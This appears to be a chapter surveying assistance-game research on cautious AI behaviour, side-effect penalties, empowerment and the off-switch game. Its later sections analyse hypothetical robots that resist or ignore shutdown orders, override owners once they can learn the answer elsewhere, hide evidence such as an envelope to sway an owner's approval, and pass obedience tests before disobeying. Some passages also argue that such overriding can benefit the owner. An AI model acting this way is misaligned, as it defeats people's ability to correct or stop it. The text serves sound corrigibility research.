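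In the building task, the better choice of robot depends on how many people teach. If a share q of those who want the L always put their block on top and the rest choose at random, the pragmatic robot earns more on average when

q > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

More than half of them must teach if the prior is 0.2, and about 98 per cent must if it is 0.01. So a pragmatic robot does the most damage when one ambiguous action overturns its strong and accurate prior. When the prior is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically.

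There is little evidence about how many people teach a robot they are working with. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. The pragmatic robot did significantly better only when there were five possible recipes, the largest number tested, but ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Although the experimenters had told them which robot was designed to expect teaching, many said they had behaved much the same with both. One said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

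## When uncertainty makes the assistant hold back

The best policy in an assistance game is the one with the highest expected reward, and that policy can be reckless even when the assistant doesn't know what its owner wants.

A household robot tidying the kitchen might find a heap of old papers. With probability 0.8 they are rubbish, and throwing them out is worth 10. With probability 0.2 the owner still needs them, and throwing them out is worth −30, because nobody can get them back. Stacking them on a shelf is worth 1 either way. Throwing them out has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is more than the 1 for shelving them. A robot that expects to learn nothing more therefore throws them out, even though one time in five this destroys papers its owner needs.

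Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues explain in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) why uncertainty doesn't help here. Maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions gives the same plan as maximising their average, so the robot acts as if it knew that throwing out the papers was worth 2. The average can still favour the safe choice if the possible loss is large enough, as it did when the wrong drink carried a penalty of 20. But the robot weighs a loss only by its size and probability.

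### When waiting is worthwhile

Now suppose the owner will be home this evening and will tell the robot whether the papers matter. Leaving the heap until then lowers the reward by 1. The robot can then throw the papers out if they are rubbish and stack them if they aren't, so the expected reward from waiting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 7.2. The robot waits, although its belief hasn't changed and it still only maximises expected reward.

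Waiting raises the expected reward from 2 to 8.2, before subtracting the penalty for the delay. This gain of 6.2 is the *option value* of leaving the papers alone, the benefit to the robot of keeping its choice open until the answer arrives. It equals the probability that the owner needs the papers, 0.2, times the difference in reward between stacking them and losing them, 31.

The owner may also come home and say nothing. If the robot gets an answer with probability q and otherwise throws the papers out that evening, waiting is worth 7.2q + (2 − 1)(1 − q) = 1 + 6.2q. This is more than 2 when q is above about 0.16. In general, it pays to wait when

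q × V > c

where V is the value of information, q is the probability that the information arrives while the choice is still open, and c is the cost of the delay.

V is positive only if the uncertainty could change which action is best. If throwing out the papers were worth either 10 or 3, it would beat stacking them in both cases, so the robot would have no reason to wait, however unsure it was about which value was right.

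The act must also be hard to undo. If the papers stayed in a bin by the door, the robot could throw them out at once and fetch them back if the owner objected. If fetching them reduces the value by u, this plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − u) = 8.2 − 0.2u, which is more than 7.2 as long as u is below 5. An assistant that acts boldly when it can reverse a mistake and holds back when it can't may have the same belief in both cases.

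The robot also needs to expect an answer, and whether it does depends on its model of the human. If it thinks q is 0.1 when it is really 0.9, it throws out the papers and averages 2 instead of 6.58. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits and averages 1.62 instead of 2. In this example, expecting too little feedback lowers the average far more than expecting too much.

Finally, even when the robot is certain to get an answer, it should wait only if the loss from waiting is less than 6.2.

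The robot may be able to wait for more than one day. If the owner answers with probability q each day and each day of waiting reduces the value by 1, waiting until the answer comes is worth 8.2 − 1/q. The threshold for q is again about 0.16, because the robot faces the same choice after a day without an answer. At q = 0.2, it waits five days on average, and waiting is worth 3.2. But a robot that is unsure of q would conclude after enough days without an answer that one was unlikely, and would throw the papers out.

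### When the goal arrives later

The delayed-specification game of Turner and colleagues extends this reasoning to longer tasks. The human reveals θ only at some later step, and until then the assistant balances R̄, the reward averaged over every possible θ, against V̄, the average of the best it could still do once it knew θ. This balance gave the pie-making robot a reason to prepare the crust, and it also gives an assistant a reason to avoid damage. Throwing out the papers lowers V̄ from 8.2 to 2, because the robot can no longer do the right thing if the owner needs them.

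If V̄ is the same in every state, the assistant can't spoil anything and should maximise the average reward. If the average reward is the same in every state, only V̄ matters. Designers who know only the average number of steps before a correction, t, can set the chance of a correction at each step to p = 1/t. Turner and colleagues recommend this because it assumes the least about the timing.

They developed the game to explain a family of methods that penalise *side effects*, harm that a written objective fails to mention. For example, a robot that earns reward only for crossing a room may break the furniture on its way. They prove that the assistant's best policy before it learns θ also maximises, with future rewards discounted by (1 − p)γ, the total of

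R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × [ V̄(s₀) − V̄(s) ]

Here s₀ is the state the world would have reached by that step under some baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and V̄(s₀) is averaged over any chance events. The expression in square brackets is how much of its ability to pursue θ the assistant has lost compared with the baseline. Its weight, p/(1 − p), is 1 when p is 0.5 and 1/9 when p is 0.1. An assistant that expects a correction soon should therefore give side effects more weight than one that expects to work uncorrected for a long time.

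The baseline, V̄(s₀), makes the formula look like a penalty, but it doesn't change which policy is best because the formula subtracts the same amount whatever the assistant does. In practical methods the baseline does matter, and Turner and colleagues admit that choosing one still relies more on judgment than on science.

One such method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, motivates with a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in its reward function. They can correct the function afterwards, but this is futile if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. AUP changes the reward to

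R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the robot could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the average change in this ability over n goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Turner found that the method produces cautious behaviour even when the n goals are random and contain no information about what the designers want.

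The penalised agent in the grid-world experiments by Turner and colleagues used AUP. In one world, an agent on its way to a target could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In the other, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's. Each score includes the most the agent could still earn after learning the true goal.

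| True goal | World with the crate | World with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random goals, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the target without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The large differences in the third row partly reflect the long horizon. The true goal subtracted 2 for the side effect, and with a discount factor of 0.996, losing 2 at every step adds up to 500. Turner and colleagues call this result unsurprising because they designed AUP to pass such tests. The last row is better evidence that the agent kept its options open. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner if that turns out to be the goal, but an agent that has pushed it there can't get it out.

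The experiments support the score as a measure of caution, but Turner and colleagues haven't derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the assistance game. They also tried AUP without the absolute value, which penalized gains in ability and rewarded losses, and the agent behaved the same as with standard AUP in both worlds. The worlds were probably too simple to show which part of the penalty produces the caution.

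Leaving things alone can also keep a robot from ever reaching the best outcome. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis, for a simplified model, that a robot makes things better if it correctly values what its objective mentions and leaves everything else unchanged. But the best outcome may require changing something the objective omits. The robot does reach that outcome if the human keeps revising the objective, so here too, caution works best when more information is coming. Each revision must let the robot trade off whatever currently brings the most benefit per unit of resources against whatever brings the least.

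### Planning for the worst case

Designers can also build caution into the planner, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that optimises her reward function as written may drive through lava when it encounters it.

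Their robot treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would like on the training maps:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

The weights w are the true values of features such as grass and dirt, and correspond to θ. The vector φ̃ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the written reward on the training maps. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about w. Lava's entry in φ̃ is zero, so the reward Alice wrote is equally likely whatever lava is worth to her, and the robot's belief about lava's value stays at the prior.

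This uncertainty would make no difference to a robot that maximised expected reward. If its prior for the value of lava were centred on zero, it would drive across lava whenever that was the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of possible weights from the robot's belief and choose the path with the best worst case:

max over paths of [ min over sampled w of w · φ(path) ]

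where φ(path) counts the features along the path. The robot takes a detour if even one sample gives lava a large enough penalty. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that the worst case in the sample approximates a low percentile of the possible rewards. Drawing more samples lowers that percentile and makes the robot more cautious.

The same rule gives a surprising answer in the example with the papers.

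| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish | Owner needs them | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | 10 | −30 | 2 | −30 |
| Stack them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the owner | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 |

A worst-case planner stacks the papers even though the owner is about to come home, because waiting might leave it with 0. Because it is cautious in this way, it has no reason to learn what the owner wants.

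The robot waits instead if it measures each reward as a shortfall from the best it could have earned with the same θ. The worst shortfall is then 31 for throwing the papers out, 9 for stacking them and only 1 for waiting. An expected-reward planner would make the same choice on either scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a worst-case planner needs a reference point and compare three: the robot's starting state, its usual behaviour on the training maps, and the rewards available on other paths. With the starting state as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Usual training behaviour worked best in their preliminary test, probably because the new maps were similar to the old ones.

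The main experiment simulated Alice's robot on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In one version, the robot had a sensor for lava but no information about its value. In another, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed on lava, and one gave a reading like the target's. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally.

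It also avoided lava when it had no lava sensor and relied on 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The experiment compared the full method only with literal obedience, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from planning for the worst case.

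Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would keep away from a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled reward functions. A planner that did only this could be even more cautious. It might avoid gold worth between 5 and 100 because the value varies so much, while a worst-case planner would collect the gold if a reward of 5 justified the trip.

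They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better. An experiment in Hadfield-Menell's thesis supports the idea that more information can replace caution. Thirty people tuned reward functions to reproduce a desired route on five grid maps, once with a separate function for each map and once with a single function for all five. When the robot combined the separate functions into one belief, it came significantly closer to the best possible reward on 100 new maps than it did with the single function. People also finished the separate functions faster and rated that process 5.49 out of 7 for speed and ease, compared with 2.35 for the single function. The robot simply maximised expected reward, so the improvement came from more information rather than more caution.

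### Keeping the person's options open

A delayed-specification game gives the assistant a reason to protect its own ability to act later. Such an assistant might resist correction, and Turner and colleagues point out that it might also wander so far away that people could no longer reach it. Another approach is for the assistant to protect the person's ability to act.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose an assistant that increases a person's *empowerment*, the extent to which their actions determine what happens next. In a simple world with predictable effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person could reach within a fixed number of steps. The general definition is

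E(s) = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; final state)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the person's actions reveal about the final state. The assistant's reward is then

R(s) = R₀(s) + c × E(s)

where R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions and c sets the weight on empowerment. The assistant doesn't have to infer what the person wants. If heavy objects block a corridor, it clears a path and lets the person decide where to go. It is restrained in the sense that it leaves the choice to them, even though it may move a lot of furniture.

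The experiment used a grid world where a simulated person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the robot could move. It compared this approach with a robot that inferred the person's goal from their movements. Each robot had 100 trials in each position, and the table shows how often the person reached the goal.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
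| Infer the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 100% |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infer the goal from all the squares | 90% | 50% |
| Increase empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The robot that inferred goals failed by putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, but this robot learned nothing more from that. A robot with a better human model might have understood the waiting as a message, like the pragmatic robot that learned its partner wanted soup. The results therefore don't show that empowerment works better than a well-played assistance game.

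Empowerment also slowed the person down. Starting from the centre, they needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other robot had a short, correct list of goals. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods.

They also ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with the help of a software copilot. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land at the target, whose location it couldn't see, and 50 with one that also earned a bonus for empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have taken too long, so the bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random simulations.

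People landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. Their agreement that the copilot made parts of the task easier was 6.4 out of 7 with the bonus and 5.55 without it. They also rated their control higher with the bonus, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said the copilot with the bonus kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over its sideways thrusters. So a measure of someone's general ability to affect the outcome can rise while they lose control over a particular action.

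People don't always want their options preserved. A bare crust can become any of three pies, which gives 1.6 bits of empowerment, but a crust with apple filling can become only one. A robot that maximized only empowerment would never add the filling, even if it knew that Alice wanted apple. V̄ avoids this problem because it weights each option by how likely the person is to want it and how much it would be worth.

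*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) bases its measure of empowerment, called effective empowerment, on the person's current behaviour instead of the greatest influence they could have. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, increasing this measure raises a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person chooses better actions more often, can eventually reach every state, and has goals spread uniformly over all states. The uniform spread is a strong assumption about θ, because people rarely want a randomly arranged kitchen as much as a tidy one.

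The idea has since spread to coding assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) criticizes these assistants for suggesting code that begins well but then implements the wrong functions. It describes a way to train a language model, without human feedback, to increase the programmer's influence over what happens next. In a user study, programmers preferred the resulting assistant to a baseline.

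An assistant that empowers its user may restrict other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 grid layouts in which such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment. When the assistant's objective also included the bystander's empowerment, that empowerment increased in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward on average, but the user earned less.

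### Inactivity that isn't caution

An assistant that does nothing may have failed to learn its task, like Laidlaw and colleagues' first PPO assistant, which built none of the house. On a single evening, it would be hard to tell such an assistant from one that was waiting for its owner, but their behavior differs when the circumstances change. The table shows what each kind of robot would do with the papers if the worst-case planner uses the original scale of rewards.

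| Situation | Maximises expected reward | Plans for the worst case | Failed to learn the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner will answer this evening | Waits | Stacks the papers | Does nothing |
| No answer will ever come | Throws them out | Stacks the papers | Does nothing |
| The robot knows they are rubbish | Throws them out | Throws them out | Does nothing |

QMDP would also wait in the second situation, as it did with the sleepy owner. It would throw out the papers only if they were certain to be rubbish. So an experimenter can test whether an assistant is holding back to get an answer by removing any prospect of one and seeing whether it acts.

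An experiment also has to measure what the assistant gets done. The main measure in *Inverse Reward Design* was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

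## Letting the human stop the assistant, and when deference ends

A robot that is about to throw out its owner's papers could first announce its plan and give the owner a chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse this choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a small assistance game about whether a robot would let a human switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, whatever the objective is, because it achieves nothing once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a member of the group, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has this reason even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, which some people had argued was necessary for a machine to resist.

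### Act, switch off or ask

The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives the human a reward of U. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for a reward of U, or switches it off, for 0.

Only the human knows U. A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that didn't consult the human would choose the better of acting and switching itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

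E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so the gain can't be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same argument shows that the value of information is never negative, with the human's decision as the observation. The gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

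With the same odds and rewards for the papers as before, acting is worth 2. Switching the robot off leaves the papers alone, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the owner stops the robot whenever the papers matter. The gain of 6 over acting is the expected loss that the owner prevents.

This works only if the robot treats the owner's decision as evidence about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect its switch.

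### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e. This is more than the 2 that acting is worth as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so deferring is better only when e is below about 0.03.

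| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Acting | Deferring to an owner who never errs | Error rate below which the robot should defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.3% |

The robot tolerates the most mistakes at 0.75. Acting and switching itself off seem equally good there, so any owner who is right more than half the time is worth consulting. In the first row, the robot is more uncertain but tolerates fewer mistakes, because it could switch itself off and be sure of doing no harm. A robot that is completely certain of U will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

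An assistant should sometimes ignore the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. The paper's own model is

P(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where a larger β again means a more reliable human. With β = 0.1, the owner wrongly stops the robot 27 per cent of the time when the papers are rubbish, but wrongly allows it to go ahead only 5 per cent of the time when they matter. Deferring is then worth about 5.6.

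If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random.

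Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of what each customer wanted. The robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Too little uncertainty is also a problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates the human's utilities from preferences the human communicates. The paper proves that when the human is fallible, the robot can have a reason to keep its off switch only if it represents its uncertainty about those utilities. A model that predicts a single reward for each action, with no measure of how wrong it might be, doesn't meet this condition. Meeting it isn't enough, because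 a robot that is 99 per cent sure still bypasses an owner who errs one time in ten.

### When the game goes on

The off-switch game ends after one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on an online forum, considers a robot that goes on working. (A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. In the first, the robot proposes to throw out the papers and the owner tells it to shut down. The robot learns that it should leave the papers alone, but it could still do the washing-up in one of the other 99 rounds. Its best policy is to ignore the shutdown order, do nothing for the rest of the round and then propose the washing-up.

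The post fixes this by giving the owner a third reply, "wait". An owner who could have said "wait" but chose to shut the robot down must think that nothing else the robot could do is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

Mistakes are also more likely in a longer game, because a plan for the whole day is harder to judge than a plan for one heap of papers. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but nobody wants a robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. Once questions carry a penalty, the best policy skips some of them. One commenter also doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, since a person asked to approve each bit a computer sends over the internet couldn't tell what the bits would do. More hopefully, the disobedient robots in the post mostly pause and look for more information, and they rarely carry out the plan the human rejected.

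### Fully updated deference

As a robot keeps learning, it moves down the table above, towards the rows where only an almost infallible owner is worth consulting. This leads to an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the problem of fully updated deference, which is that an assistant no longer has a reason to let people decide once it has learned everything it can about what they want.

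Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts to make blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now guesses between the other two, it will get only half of the possible value on average, so it should let itself be switched off if people would do better than that without it. But it could get more value than it would from guessing or being switched off if it refused to be switched off, found out which of the two is right and then made that.

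Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. They write that with another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The example with the papers shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, the owner errs one time in ten, and the robot can settle the question by searching the owner's files, which lowers the reward by c. When the owner reaches for the switch, the probability that the papers are rubbish falls, by Bayes' rule, to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Throwing them out would then be worth −17.7, so a robot that couldn't search the files would let the owner switch it off. A robot that can search them expects 0.31 × 10 − c, or about 3.1 − c, from staying on,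 so it resists if c is less than 3.1. An assistant that is still very uncertain may therefore resist if it expects to learn the answer some other way, so the objection doesn't apply only to assistants that have finished learning.

One reply is that the owner should want this. The robot in the example throws the papers out only if they are rubbish, and the owner is better off than if the robot had obeyed a mistaken order. Deferring is only a way to get the right result, and it should end when the assistant can get that result more reliably by itself. An assistant that considers the possible harm would also learn a great deal before doing anything drastic, because even a small chance of preventing a very large loss justifies a long delay.

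Russell made a related reply to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that the AI would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. It would start with a weak prior and converge only gradually on what people want. He also said that a method for learning human values is real progress even if it doesn't guarantee the right answer, just as an algorithm for square roots is more useful than trying to guess the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method would be simpler than a full description of what people want. But he said that if the method arrives at the wrong answer, learning it from people doesn't make the AI any easier to stop.

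An assistant can also be confidently wrong. Suppose the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, but they are letters that the owner treasures. The robot believes that the owner would object nine times in ten if the papers mattered and one time in ten if they didn't, so each objection divides the odds that they are rubbish by nine. After one objection the robot is still 99.1 per cent sure, and throwing the papers out still seems to be worth 9.6. Three objections will make the robot stop, but only if it treats each one as new evidence. If it attributes them all to the owner's stubbornness, the second and third make no difference. If it had started out certain that the owner didn't want the papers, no number of objections would stop it.

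So the reply is sound if the true reward is among the assistant's hypotheses and its model of the human is accurate. Yudkowsky's objection matters most when one of these conditions fails, which is also when people most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell himself said on AXRP that using current technology to design a system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because current inference methods can't track the uncertainty that a very advanced system would need.

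### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how a robot's hypotheses affect whether it obeys. In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. They compare the robot's average reward with that of a robot that always obeys. If the robot has the right prior and the right model of the human, the best policy is never worse than blind obedience, and the two are the same only when the human is perfectly rational. The robot eventually learns to follow only the orders that are right. This takes longer when the human makes more mistakes, but the robot then gains more in the end by disobeying.

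The robot may stop deferring when its hypotheses leave out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot controls the lights and assumes that its owner's reward either always rises or always falls with brightness. The owner orders the middle setting. Neither hypothesis makes that setting best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and picks the brightest or the dimmest.

In simulations, robots that were missing features of the reward obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that, with some positive probability, a robot with an incomplete model of the person's preferences keeps choosing worse actions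 than it could indefinitely, even as it gains experience.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice the problem. The robot ignores its prior and calculates the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the reward parameters that best explain the orders. After a single order, the best action under this estimate is nearly always the one the human ordered, unless no possible parameters could justify it. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately. If the best action under the estimate often differs from the order, the robot's hypotheses are probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Using the maximum likelihood estimate also means that the robot's choices don't change if the designer misjudges how error-prone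 the human is. The humans were simulated too, and they made exactly the kind of random errors that the robot expected.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers programming errors. In one game, an action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both equally likely. A safe alternative is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates that the first action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore expects this action to beat both the safe alternative and shutdown whatever θ is. Although it is uncertain about θ, the human's order has no value to it as information, because no order can change its choice.

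In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These games lower the average reward by 2.5, and the reward in any game is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. An off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, since it requires the robot's belief to be correct. Carey adds that an assistant would be reliably corrigible only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation.

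Carey also shows how an error could go undetected by Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always carries out the bad one when it acts on its own judgment. Its human keeps ordering the good action. To the robot, this looks like the only sensible option, so it predicts every order correctly and passes the test. It then stops obeying and does the bad action instead. If the good action is to shut down, the robot permanently ignores the order to shut down.

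Bobu (2023) develops a more general check in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, in which the robot estimates how well the features it knows can explain what the human does. In one of her examples, a robot arm hands someone a cup of coffee. The robot may consider only how efficiently it moves and how upright it holds the cup, while the person also wants it to stay away from their face and laptop. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the push well.

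Bayes' rule alone doesn't reveal this, because it compares the hypotheses only with one another. If one hypothesis gives the person's behaviour a probability of 0.001 and the only other gives it 0.0001, a robot that initially considered them equally likely becomes 91 per cent sure of the first, although both explain the behaviour badly. Bobu's robot can instead conclude that its features are inadequate. She applies the idea to cases where people demonstrate a task, push a robot's arm to correct it or steer it remotely.

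A check like this might also catch Carey's sign error, because the human would keep giving orders that looked like mistakes to the robot. It can't catch the robot that confuses two actions, since that robot's hypotheses fit everything it sees. Poor fit may also arise because the robot is missing a feature or because the person is careless, and these causes call for opposite responses.

### When the human sees less than the assistant

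A person who never makes a mistake may still judge an action poorly if they can't see what the assistant sees. Suppose the heap is equally likely to be adverts or bills, and only the robot has looked. Only the owner knows whether they have paid their bills, and the probability that they have is 0.6. Throwing out adverts or paid bills is worth 10, and throwing out unpaid bills is worth −30. The chance of a loss is again 0.2. The robot can ask whether it may throw the papers out, but it can't describe them.

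If the robot always asks, an owner who has paid says yes. An owner who hasn't paid says no, because letting the robot go ahead would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 on average. Always asking therefore earns 0.6 × 10 = 6. Suppose instead that the robot throws out adverts without asking and asks only about bills. An owner who knows this policy can infer from being asked that the papers are bills, and so always gives the right answer. This earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, the most possible, so the best robot acts without asking half the time even though the owner is perfectly rational.

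The robot may defer less when the owner knows more. If the owner has forgotten whether they paid, the bills are too risky to throw out. The robot can leave them alone and ask only about adverts, and the owner can safely say yes every time. This earns 5, the most the two can get, and the robot never has to bypass the owner. If the owner then checks their bank account and remembers, the best robot stops asking about adverts. In this example, the robot could ask every time and still earn 8 if it could say what the papers were. But more communication doesn't increase deference in every such game.

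The assistant may even have a reason to control what the person sees. If an official-looking envelope on top of a heap of adverts would make the owner say no, the robot could earn 10 instead of 0 by removing the envelope before it asked. This helps the owner if the robot is right about the papers, but if it is wrong, it has removed the evidence that would have led the owner to stop it.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under several conditions, an assistance-game player will shut down when an attentive human would want it to. Two of the conditions are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what the human has observed. Neither is likely to hold all the time in a large organisation or a busy household.

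### Options that people can't compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe another way a sensible person can look unreliable. In RLHF, people often have to pick the better of two answers even if they can't compare them, and someone who can't compare them may choose one today and the other tomorrow.

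Suppose the robot asks whether to keep a box of old family letters or make room for a child's desk. The owner can't weigh one against the other, and their answer changes from day to day. A robot that assumes everyone can rank all their options may interpret the changing answers as a 50 per cent error rate, which is too high for it to defer in any row of the earlier table. It would then decide for itself, even though it has no better basis for deciding than the owner does.

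The robot could instead infer that the owner values the two options equally, but then a slightly bigger desk should be enough to decide between them. If the owner still hesitates, a robot that assumes complete preferences has little choice but to attribute the hesitation to poor judgement.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices between incomparable options make a person appear boundedly rational, meaning that they reason as well as their limited abilities allow. They address this by letting the robot represent *incomplete preferences*, in which a person may neither prefer one option to the other nor value them equally. The robot no longer has to treat every reversed choice as a mistake, so it still has a reason to defer to people who are otherwise reliable.

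### Taking the off switch out of the calculation

In all these cases, the assistant decides whether to defer by calculating the value of deferring. A designer could instead make it obey every order to shut down, whatever it calculates. Carey shows that this can fix the problem in his game. The human orders the robot to take the safe alternative, then orders it to shut down if it ignores the first order. Robots without the error earn 1, while faulty robots shut down and earn 0, so the average is 0.9.

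The rescue fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, since a faulty robot expects to gain by doing so. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because even robots that work properly would then shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing would make it indifferent between the two, but it would then avoid the switch for the slightest benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey recommends a small, separate module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough for programmers to verify. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior and reward function are wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

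Benavoli and colleagues propose putting the shutdown order first in the robot's preferences. The robot compares its options by whether they obey the order, and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown. They call this "non-Archimedean" in their title because, with ordinary numbers, a large enough reward for the task would outweigh any penalty. They make the preference depend on the shutdown order, so that the robot has no general preference for being on or off.

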